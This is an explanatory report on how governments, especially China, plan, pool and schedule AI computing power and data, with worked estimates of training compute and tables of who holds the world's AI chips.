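# How governments plan and pool computing power and data for AI, and what this does to the pace and oversight of development

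## Compute and data as resources a state can plan

Training an AI model takes very large amounts of computing power (compute) and data. Several governments now plan both as national resources, much as they plan electricity or water. China, the European Union, the United States, Britain, India and South Korea each run programmes that build computing sites, pay for time on them, or open up data that developers could not otherwise use. Some proposals go further and would put a country's whole AI effort into a single national project or use shared computing to supervise developers.

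The comparison with electricity suits compute better than data. An unused hour on a chip is lost, and two users cannot both have the same hour. But any number of people can use the same dataset, and copying it costs almost nothing. Governments therefore have to ration compute, while planning data is mostly a matter of deciding who may see it and for what purpose.

### What a large training run takes

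AI computing runs on accelerators, chips built to carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute whose estimates provide much of what outsiders know about AI compute.

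A language model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a mass of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Larger models do better, but only if developers also train them on more text, so a model ten times the size, trained on ten times the text, takes a hundred times the arithmetic. Developers kept spending more because the gains were so regular that researchers spoke of scaling laws. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts this history.

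One such operation is a FLOP, and chip makers rate speed in FLOP per second. The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips run well below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other; 40% of peak is a reasonable figure for a large run. (This share is called utilisation, a term also used for the share of machines that customers have rented.) An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one H100 running for 100 days at 40% performs about 3.5×10^21 FLOP, and 100,000 of them perform about 3.5×10^26.

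Public programmes usually hand out compute in GPU-hours, meaning the use of one GPU for one hour. The 100,000-chip run takes 240 million GPU-hours. A research group with a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours gets about 1.4×10^22 FLOP, or 1/24,000 of the compute in that run.

The peak speed of 10^15 applies to arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rating when it converts other chips into H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same total speed. The choice of precision alone can make two honest estimates of the same training run differ by a factor of two.

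For comparison with the worked example, Epoch AI's summary of key findings lists the largest known training run as Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's count, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP did so in February 2025, and the institute projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Outsiders have to estimate the computing power used to train the newest models from the hardware. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Infobae's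 *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run took 90 to 120 days but gives no source. If that is right, and if a Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, the formula gives between 8×10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, or twice that if OpenAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic.

A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a similar amount of training compute for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. He assumed that a 300-megawatt site, which could hold about 200,000 H100s, ran at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization for three months, which gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP. These figures are estimates, not measurements, but it is fair to put the largest runs of 2026 at around 10^27 FLOP, give or take a factor of two. That is about three times the worked example.

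Infobae estimates that the Astra run cost $500 million to $1 billion to operate, assuming a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. A rich state could pay that, but it would find it harder to keep up with the growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a government ordered a machine to match today's largest run and switched it on two years later, the machine would, on that trend, be 25 times too small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if its trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power.

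Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and that this contribution could end after 2027, because developers do better to wait for faster chips and better methods than to start a run that takes too long.

The final training run is only part of the expense of developing a model, so a state that buys enough chips for one big run still has less computing power than a leading developer. Most of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By December 2025 the largest single data centre could do more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, according to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025).

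### Three kinds of data

General pretraining depends on public web text (pages, forums, code and books that anyone can download) because no other source is big enough. The commenter who estimated the size of Mythos reckons that developers use compute best at about 120 tokens per active parameter (large models use only some of their parameters for any one token). At 10^27 FLOP, that works out to 1.2 trillion active parameters and about 144 trillion tokens of text, and no ministry or company archive holds that much prose.

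Company data is what firms gather from customers, staff and machines, such as purchases, clicks, support calls and engineering files. Much of it is already used in AI, though often in systems that get little news coverage. The software that ranks an Instagram feed, for example, learns from what users do. It is a large transformer, the same family of model that underlies chatbots, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Firms can also use their own records to adapt a general model to their trade, and they seldom have a reason to share those records with a competitor.

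Public bodies keep hospital files, land and tax registers, weather observations, maps and court judgments. These records are most useful for specialised models, such as a system that predicts disease from patient histories, which cannot be trained on web data. They add little to general pretraining, except for official text in languages with little material online. Much of this data is sensitive, and people provided it for other purposes, so using it to train a model is called a secondary use. Governments that permit secondary use of hospital records often require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where approved users analyse the data without removing it.

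A state has the most control over public records, which frontier developers have needed less than other data. It can also set copyright rules for the web, but developers have already copied most of the web. Whether public records become more valuable to developers depends partly on whether the web runs out of new data for them to use.

The 2022 version of Epoch AI's *Will We Run Out of Data?* forecast that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. The later version, as Longterm Wiki summarises it, put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that it would run out between 2026 and 2032. By the arithmetic above, a training run of 10^27 FLOP already needs about half that stock.

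Three things have changed since then. Developers now get more training data from the text they have by having a model rewrite it. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and that rephrased passages on general knowledge and mathematics worked better than repeated passes over the originals. Training has also shifted towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success, so part of the demand for data is now for problems with checkable answers rather than more prose. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates a speed-up in capabilities to roughly the months when developers made that shift. Finally, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better algorithms and better-chosen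 data cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, although relaxing the assumptions can change some of the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The data shortage has not gone away. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects enough data for the largest model of 2026, but a 4.5-fold shortfall for a 2028 model trained with 2×10^28 FLOP. These are one person's estimates, and it is unclear how far rewritten text and reinforcement learning would fill the gap. Still, they suggest why governments think the data they control might be worth something.

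### Who has the compute now

Private companies hold nearly all of the world's AI compute, and a few hold most of it. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the firms that own the largest cloud data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of some 5 million H100s, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is large relative to China's official stock, but adding it would still leave China with under a tenth of the world total.

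AI developers don't necessarily own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. The following are Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power that the five best-supplied frontier developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
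| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share of running chips is then 38% or about half, respectively. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that they probably had less than half, with OpenAI alone at 10% to 15%. The rest serves smaller model makers, other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and scientific work such as biology.

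On those figures, more than half of the world's AI chips may be doing something other than frontier work. A planner might see that as slack, but it may not last. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples. They would then hold 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, frontier developers could expand only as fast as factories produce chips.

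Large technology companies invest far more in computing power than any public programme does. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to a Financial Times tally cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). In February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) had reported a forecast of about $650 billion. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that by late October the companies' guidance was $720 billion to $740 billion, and that they had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone.

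The total is approximate. Amazon reports cash spending, while Microsoft and Meta include some leases, according to *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026* (2026). Some of the money also goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share at about three-quarters for a slightly different group of firms. The same share of this total would be around $540 billion.

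### What a government can do about it

Governments have six main levers over compute, and most programmes combine two or three.

| Lever | What the government does | What happens to the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Build and own | Pays for a machine and chooses its users | More chips in public hands |
| Buy access time | Commits to a share of the hours on a machine that others build and run | The commitment helps the builder raise money; the state controls only its own hours |
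| Subsidise prices | Pays part of the bill when approved users rent private chips | Chips stay private, and more users can afford them |
| Connect existing sites | Links data centres and schedules jobs across them | No new chips, but fewer idle ones |
| Allocate by application or contest | Has panels or competitions decide who gets hours | Hours move to the winners |
| Requisition | Orders private owners to serve the state's purposes first | Chips move from commercial work to the state's |

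China's national network is the largest attempt to connect existing sites. When people discuss requisition, they usually mean the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US president put government orders ahead of private ones.

Any of the six can produce pooled compute, meaning capacity that many users can reach under one set of access rules, whoever owns it. Pooling does not by itself make a large training run possible. If a state divides a public stock of 10,000 H100s among 100 teams, each team can perform 3.5×10^23 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is plenty for a specialised model but about one three-thousandth of the largest runs of 2026. A single team with all 10,000 chips would still reach only 3.5×10^25 FLOP. To train at the frontier, a state would need far more chips. It would also need consolidation, which means bringing compute held by several organisations under one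 decision-maker so that it can serve a single run.

Spending more may not quickly increase the supply of AI chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, three firms make most of the specialised memory they use, and demand exceeds what these companies can deliver. In the short run, a government that buys accelerators is often taking them from another buyer, which does more to redistribute computing power than to increase it. The purchase can still be worthwhile if the other buyer would have used the chips for something less valuable, such as advertising.

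The first question to ask about any programme is whether coordination speeds up the most advanced AI development. It could do so by putting more computation into the largest runs, or by giving frontier researchers data or experiments they would otherwise lack. A programme's announced capacity in exaFLOPS (10^18 floating-point operations per second) is poor evidence of either. Better evidence is how many chips are running, how many of them one team can use at once, and whether they would have existed without the programme.

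The other question is whether coordination makes AI development easier to govern. To govern a training run, an authority has to know that it is happening and be able to attach conditions to it, refuse it or stop it. A state that allocates computing time has these powers over the people who apply for it, but the allocation gives it no power over a company that rents a million chips elsewhere. Governments also govern compute without owning or pooling it, through measures such as American export controls on advanced chips and laws that impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. A public compute programme improves oversight only if it adds some control that these measures do not provide.

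## China: linking data centres into one national network

China's national computing network began as a decision about where to put data centres. Most companies and users are in the east, where land and power are expensive, while the western provinces have room and cheap electricity. In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a project to process data from the east in western data centres. It set up eight national computing hubs and ten clusters across fourteen provinces, regions and cities, according to an October 2026 article by the network engineer Liu Yunjie in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, translated by the newsletter Ginger River Review. Some of the hubs are in the east. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

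At the end of 2023, planners who had been choosing sites for data centres also wanted to influence which machine each job runs on. Five government bodies issued implementation opinions, including the state planner (the National Development and Reform Commission, or NDRC) and the National Data Administration, a new agency that also runs data policy. They wanted a comprehensive computing system to take basic shape by the end of 2025, according to Li (2024), in *Plan to Accelerate National Computing Power Network Development*. The hubs were to supply most of the country's computing and to pool ordinary servers, AI accelerators and supercomputers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*.

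The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, keeps both aims. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the state will keep building the network and its scheduling platforms to send work to underused data centres, and will take back control over where local governments build. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", their term for growth led by technology. The network takes up one clause in the ninth of the guidelines' 19 tasks, according to the summary in the National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), though some news coverage treated the guidelines as a computing policy. The full text, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *受权发布丨中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), ends with a warning to officials against bubbles and blind investment. A week after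 the guidelines were issued, President Xi Jinping visited the hub at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where he praised the industry's growth and repeated the warning.

The newest document is a roadmap dated 26 November 2026 from the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the NDRC. It mainly covers telecommunications, including 6G and satellites. Its computing sections cover clusters of more than 10,000 cards (circuit boards that each carry an accelerator), faster links between hubs and users, and a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing, according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks, eyes 6G rollout*. If a unified platform is still a goal for 2030, existing platforms presumably fall short of one.

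### How a job is supposed to find a machine

A scheduler first needs data on which machines exist and how busy they are. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a trial platform that collects this data from data centres. The laboratory's staff can see how much AI computing capacity each region has, its load and how much of it is in use, according to Wang and Wu (2026) in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*.

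The sites then need common standards. A program written for Nvidia's chips will not run on Huawei's Ascend chips until someone adapts it, and two operators may measure the same capacity in different ways. In January 2026 a national committee started work on 12 standards for the network, covering how sites report to the monitoring platform, how operators pool different machines, and how they meter and bill for use. In April more than 60 experts were still reviewing drafts of two of them, according to SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026). The industry ministry's parallel action plan for connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets a 2026 deadline for common identifiers for public computing and a 2028 deadline for standardised connections across the country.

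The third step is to match jobs to machines. A user states what the job needs, and the scheduler looks for a site that has the right chips, charges an acceptable price and can finish in time. A separate "China computing power platform" lists more than 2,000 computing products and connects to more than 300 large models, according to Xinhua. Some regions run their own schedulers. In the south-west, the Chongqing municipal government's draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, would bring in computing from Xinjiang, in the far north-west, and raise the AI capacity the city can schedule from 30,000 petaFLOPS in 2025 to 110,000 in 2027.

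The data then has to reach the machine. Operators had built more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and other key regions by June 2026, and the November roadmap adds links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second. Speed also depends on latency, the delay before data arrives. In Hubei province, China Mobile, one of the three state telecoms companies, offers a latency of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 across the province and 10 between Wuhan and the eight hubs. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a site 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds.

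Pricing is the least developed step. Power companies can shift demand by charging less at night. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, as saying that Chinese computing has no such time-of-use pricing. Capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at other times, and customers who could wait save nothing by doing so. The NDRC said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in the network, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). That will be difficult without prices that reflect when and where computing is plentiful.

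### Which jobs can go west

Remote surgery, self-driving cars and high-speed trading need computers nearby, but film rendering and the training of large models can wait in a queue and run far away. Training text is also small enough to move, though training video takes up far more space. The 144 trillion tokens in the earlier estimate for a frontier run would fill roughly 600 terabytes, which a single 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry in under four hours.

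It is less clear where inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, should take place. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a critical account of the project, argues that inference needs low latency, so eastern data ends up being processed in the east. Cars and voice calls do need low latency, but a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, and its user won't notice another 20 milliseconds. Much inference could probably move west if the western sites had suitable chips and reliable links.

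Electricity is the main reason to move computing work to regions such as Inner Mongolia. Computing centres there pay about 0.33 yuan ($0.048) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze delta, according to a China Mobile manager in Inner Mongolia cited by Global Times. One project in the region sends wind and solar power directly to a computing cluster without using the public grid.

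The gap in electricity prices is wide, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. If an H100 draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power use, moving it from the east to Inner Mongolia saves about $0.10 per GPU-hour, or 3% to 4% of a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50. One extra idle hour in every twenty would outweigh that saving.

Chinese chips deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). Using them raises the saving from cheap power to between $0.33 and $1 for the same amount of work. The western hubs therefore become more attractive as China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own.

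### What operators have connected

The official figures describe a network that can see far more than it can direct.

| What officials count | PetaFLOPS | Share of national AI compute at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute the trial platform could schedule, end of 2025 | 110,000 | about 7%, if the figures are comparable |
| AI compute the trial platform monitored, spring 2026 | 1,370,000 | about 72% |
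| National AI compute, end of June 2026 | 2,185,000 | 100% |

The 7% is the schedulable capacity of 110,000 petaFLOPS as a share of the national total, which was 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. Both numbers, and the count of 1,129 monitored facilities, come from a National Data Administration report summarised by Global Times (2026). The summary describes the schedulable capacity as "computing power" but the national total as "intelligent" computing power, the Chinese term for AI compute, so the two may not cover the same machines.

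Numerical precision also makes the figures hard to compare. A year earlier, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the National Data Administration's annual report on digital development, put the country's total computing power, AI and otherwise, at 280 exaFLOPS, or 280,000 petaFLOPS, in 32-bit arithmetic. Computing power is rated higher at lower precision, so the jump from 280,000 to 1.59 million can't be read as growth.

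The newer totals probably use 16-bit arithmetic. If so, China had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, which is close to the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for China's official stock and its smuggled chips. The growth rate is harder to accept. The June 2026 total was 177% above the year before, which implies that China had about 790,000 petaFLOPS in June 2025 and that the total doubled in the next six months. Chinese operators may have installed that much computing power in six months, or the agencies may have counted differently.

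On the same assumption, the schedulable pool at the end of 2025 was about as fast as 110,000 H100s. That is slightly faster than the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, but the pool was spread over many sites and types of chip.

A larger block of capacity opened in July 2026 in the central city of Zhengzhou. This "core node" of the national supercomputing internet, a platform for sharing supercomputing and AI capacity, can offer outside users more than 100,000 cards. It is the platform's largest single domestic pool, according to a Securities Times report relayed by Global Times (2026). The node's capacity also depends on how fast its cards are. UDN reports that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips produce between a sixth and a third as many tokens per day as those with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. If the Zhengzhou cards perform like Huawei's, the node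 can serve about as many users as 17,000 to 33,000 H800s.

Planners have had more success in steering construction. According to Wang and Wu, the eight hubs, including those in the east, held over 80% of national AI compute by March 2026. By May, Inner Mongolia alone had about a seventh. Large new sites have also become more energy-efficient. *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, credits the project with adding capacity, improving efficiency and raising the share of renewable power, despite problems in carrying it out. This is a fair assessment of the construction programme, but it doesn't show that the sites work as one network.

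### Idle machines during a shortage

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing four sources, that Chinese data centres were running at about 20% to 30% of capacity. Local governments had been building them quickly. A review of procurement documents found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. More than 100 projects were cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

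The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Centre, a government research body, was already warning that many local governments were building data centres to suit equipment suppliers' sales plans, when China still had few AI applications that needed the capacity. Investors expected state bodies to become customers, and local leaders wanted the investment for their growth figures. Provinces outside the official hubs also built data centres. Shaanxi, for example, built 22 large ones in the hope of becoming a hub later, according to The Strategist.

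The mix of chips made things worse. Many publicly backed projects had tacit orders to prefer Chinese hardware, and they bought it from several makers whose products do not work well together. A centre with 500 cards from one maker and 500 from another cannot easily offer a customer 1,000 cards. If it splits one training job across both, the faster cards spend much of their time waiting for the slower ones.

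Distance also kept customers away. Planners had wanted latency of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and many remote sites missed that target. Some western areas had too little fibre to carry large volumes of data, so operators paid more for transmission, which offset part of their savings on power. Cities such as Beijing and Shanghai also gave AI companies more generous vouchers for computing than some western cities, which drew demand back east.

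Beijing responded by limiting construction and planning to sell the surplus. The Chinese government's 2024 action plan on greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, called for operators across the country to fill at least 60% of their rack space by the end of 2025. It also said that a city should not, in principle, plan another large data centre if an established one there is less than half full. Both rules are based on how many racks are occupied, and an occupied rack can still hold idle chips.

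In 2025 the NDRC reviewed the whole sector and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require a signed purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use before new projects could go ahead. Meanwhile the industry ministry and the state telecoms companies worked on a national cloud service to sell the spare capacity.

Demand then grew faster than almost anyone had planned for. By March 2026, Chinese users and companies were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that in April the developer Zhipu refunded users of its coding service after restricting sales, and Moonshot repeatedly limited access to its Kimi model. TrendForce's *AI Compute Prices Rise Across China* (2026) reports that Tencent followed Alibaba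 and Baidu in raising its prices for AI computing. Second-hand prices also rose. According to TrendForce, a server system with Nvidia H200 chips cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, and more than a year later it was worth 3 million.

This demand did not absorb the whole surplus. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced computing was in short supply in July 2026, while incompatible software and poor scheduling left part of the lower and middle tiers underused. Zheng told the November conference that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time". He wants operators to measure how much productive work their chips do, because a chip can be installed and assigned to a customer without doing useful work.

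Some of the unused space in Chinese data centres has never held any chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and attribute both to the industry's history of renting space to many small customers. Goldman Sachs found that tenants were moving into new buildings more slowly than expected, partly because they could not get enough chips. A scheduler can send work to idle chips only if they run software that someone wants to use, and it cannot make use of racks that have no chips.

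The 20% to 30% figure is therefore out of date for good chips, which are scarce, but may still be about right for the worst sites. The official totals for 2026 cover capacity but not use, so they do not show how large the remaining surplus is.

### Training across 2,000 kilometres

Scattered computing capacity would be much more useful if Chinese engineers could join distant sites into one machine. Liu writes in *Qiushi* that, in tests in China, large AI models have been trained across sites 2,000 kilometres apart at up to 98% of the efficiency of a single site. He calls his proposed network "high-speed rail for computing power" and presents it as a way around the blockade on advanced chips. Liu is chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a state-backed institute that develops such networks, and *Qiushi* is a political journal that would not be expected to publish a full technical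 report.

The percentage means little without the size of the model, the number of chips and the speed of the link, and Ginger River Review's summary of the tests gives none of the three. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different text. After every step, the sites exchange their corrections to the parameters to keep the copies identical. The larger the model, the more data they must send. With a model of 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a site sends 20 billion bytes per step, which takes 0.4 seconds on a 400-gigabit link. If a step lasts several seconds, software can avoid nearly all of that delay by sending corrections while the chips are still computing, so a score of 98% would not be surprising.

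A frontier model is much harder to train across sites. In the earlier estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP trains a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters on 144 trillion tokens. If each step covers 100 million tokens and the run lasts 100 days, there are 1.44 million steps of six seconds each. Each site would have to send 2.4 trillion bytes per step, which would take 48 seconds over one 400-gigabit link. Eight fully used links would cut that to six seconds, the length of a step. If the model used only a tenth of its parameters for any one token, it would have 12 trillion in total and might need 80 links.

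That is a lot of capacity to reserve for one customer, but modern fibre can carry it because a single fibre holds many channels. Developers can also exchange corrections less often, at some risk to the model's quality. The delay of 10 milliseconds each way hardly matters when a step takes six seconds.

Lost data matters more. Liu cites experiments on traditional networks in which losing more than 0.5% of packets (the small units of data that networks send) halved transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% cut it almost to zero. A frontier training run would need links that lose almost no data for months.

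Even perfect links between data centres would leave China short of chips. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. The whole pool that the trial platform could schedule at the end of 2025 would need about 260 days for the same run, even if every chip worked on it and mixing chip types caused no slowdown. Long-distance training could still help a Chinese developer that has two or three good clusters but no single site large enough for its next model. It would help much less with hundreds of small centres with different types of chips, where much of the idle capacity is.

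### The $295 billion plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a five-year programme of data centre construction. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, and the planners hope to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. Including the power grid could raise the total to at least $735 billion. The plan was at an early stage, and the people who described it said details could change.

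Spread evenly, $295 billion is $59 billion a year, or about 8% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. It is larger relative to spending by Chinese companies. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course for about $100 billion of capital spending in 2026, twice the previous year's level, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by UDN. The $295 billion excludes private spending, so the programme could raise China's total investment by more than half, provided the state does not outbid private companies for the same chips.

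At least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Goldman Sachs estimates that the capital cost of a given amount of computing is two to four times as high with Chinese chips as with imported ones. A chip budget with 80% spent on Chinese products would therefore buy only 40% to 60% as much computing as one spent entirely on imports.

China cannot buy freely on that market. Washington has banned sales of the best chips. It agreed to let Nvidia sell the older H200, but shipments had not begun by June, and Beijing has blocked its own companies from buying some American chips they could legally have bought, according to Lin (2026) in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. The 80% target makes more sense as support for the chip industry. It gives Huawei and its rivals guaranteed orders and a reason to improve their software, but developers have to use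 slower machines in the meantime. Whether that speeds up Chinese AI depends on how quickly the chips improve and whether Chinese factories can make enough for both the state and private buyers.

### Where the leading developers get their compute

The largest Chinese developers rely mainly on capacity they own or lease. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance will have about 5.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China by the end of 2026, Alibaba 3.9 and Tencent 2.4. Together that is nearly half of the country's 24 gigawatts, although some of it runs ordinary cloud services. The state telecoms companies own about a third of national capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but a company that leases space from them typically brings its own servers and decides what those servers do.

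Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, including hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud companies. SemiAnalysis expects the data centre capacity they lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that their demand has helped push wholesale lease prices in Hong Kong up by 90% since the start of 2026. *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* (Ma, 2026) notes that the United States has begun to restrict remote access to advanced chips. If those controls hold, domestic capacity will become more valuable. For now, a monitoring platform in Shenzhen cannot track training that a Chinese company runs in Malaysia or Texas.

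Smaller developers have more to gain from a public pool, since they cannot spend tens of billions of dollars on their own sites. Yet Zhipu and Moonshot were turning customers away in April 2026, when the trial platform was already running and part of the country's capacity was unused. The pool evidently lacked what they needed or could not deliver it in time.

DeepSeek, whose R1 model made it famous in early 2025, has taken another route to the state's resources. It began as a hedge fund's side project and at first refused all outside capital, including the state's, to keep its distance from Beijing. By June 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund, and it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Lin reports that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors who could provide access to computing over those who offered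 only money. He attributes this more to the shortage of compute than to any wish to align with the government.

The deal under discussion was an investment, and Lin does not suggest that DeepSeek would get its chips through the national scheduler. For a frontier developer, a shareholder who can supply a large block of matching chips for months is more useful than a platform that finds spare hours at many sites. Such a shareholder may also be more useful to the state. Officials can use the scheduler to see that a cluster is busy, but an investor who also supplies the chips can ask what the developer is training and has some power to make it stop.

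## China: making data something that can be owned and traded

Chinese planners want data, like computing jobs, to move to wherever it is most useful. They class it as a factor of production, one of the basic inputs to an economy, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The Party's Central Committee added data to that list in 2019, and a 2020 policy document confirmed this, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The commission advises Congress and sees data as an area of rivalry with China.

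The label matters because Chinese policy relies on markets to allocate factors of production, and a market needs rules on who may sell, what price they may charge and who earns the income. Sharing data doesn't use it up, so the country gains when a hospital lets a developer train a model on its records. But the hospital takes on work and legal risk, and gets nothing unless someone pays. DigiChina's *China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource* describes the aim as getting data to those who can use it productively. According to *China activates data in the national interest*, from the German think tank MERICS, China's leaders also believe that such a market needs supervision to run safely and efficiently.

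The National Data Administration (NDA) has been responsible for building this market since October 2023. It reports to the NDRC, drafts basic data rules, and coordinates how public bodies and companies share and develop data, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). The internet regulator still runs security reviews of data leaving the country.

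In October 2026 the government created China National Data Group, the hundredth state-owned enterprise under direct central control, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. The group will do the commercial work of gathering, processing and marketing data, while the NDA sets policy, according to Choi's *중 데이터 개발 전담 중앙 국유기업 출범, AI 산업 육성 가속*. At least nine provinces and cities already had their own data groups.

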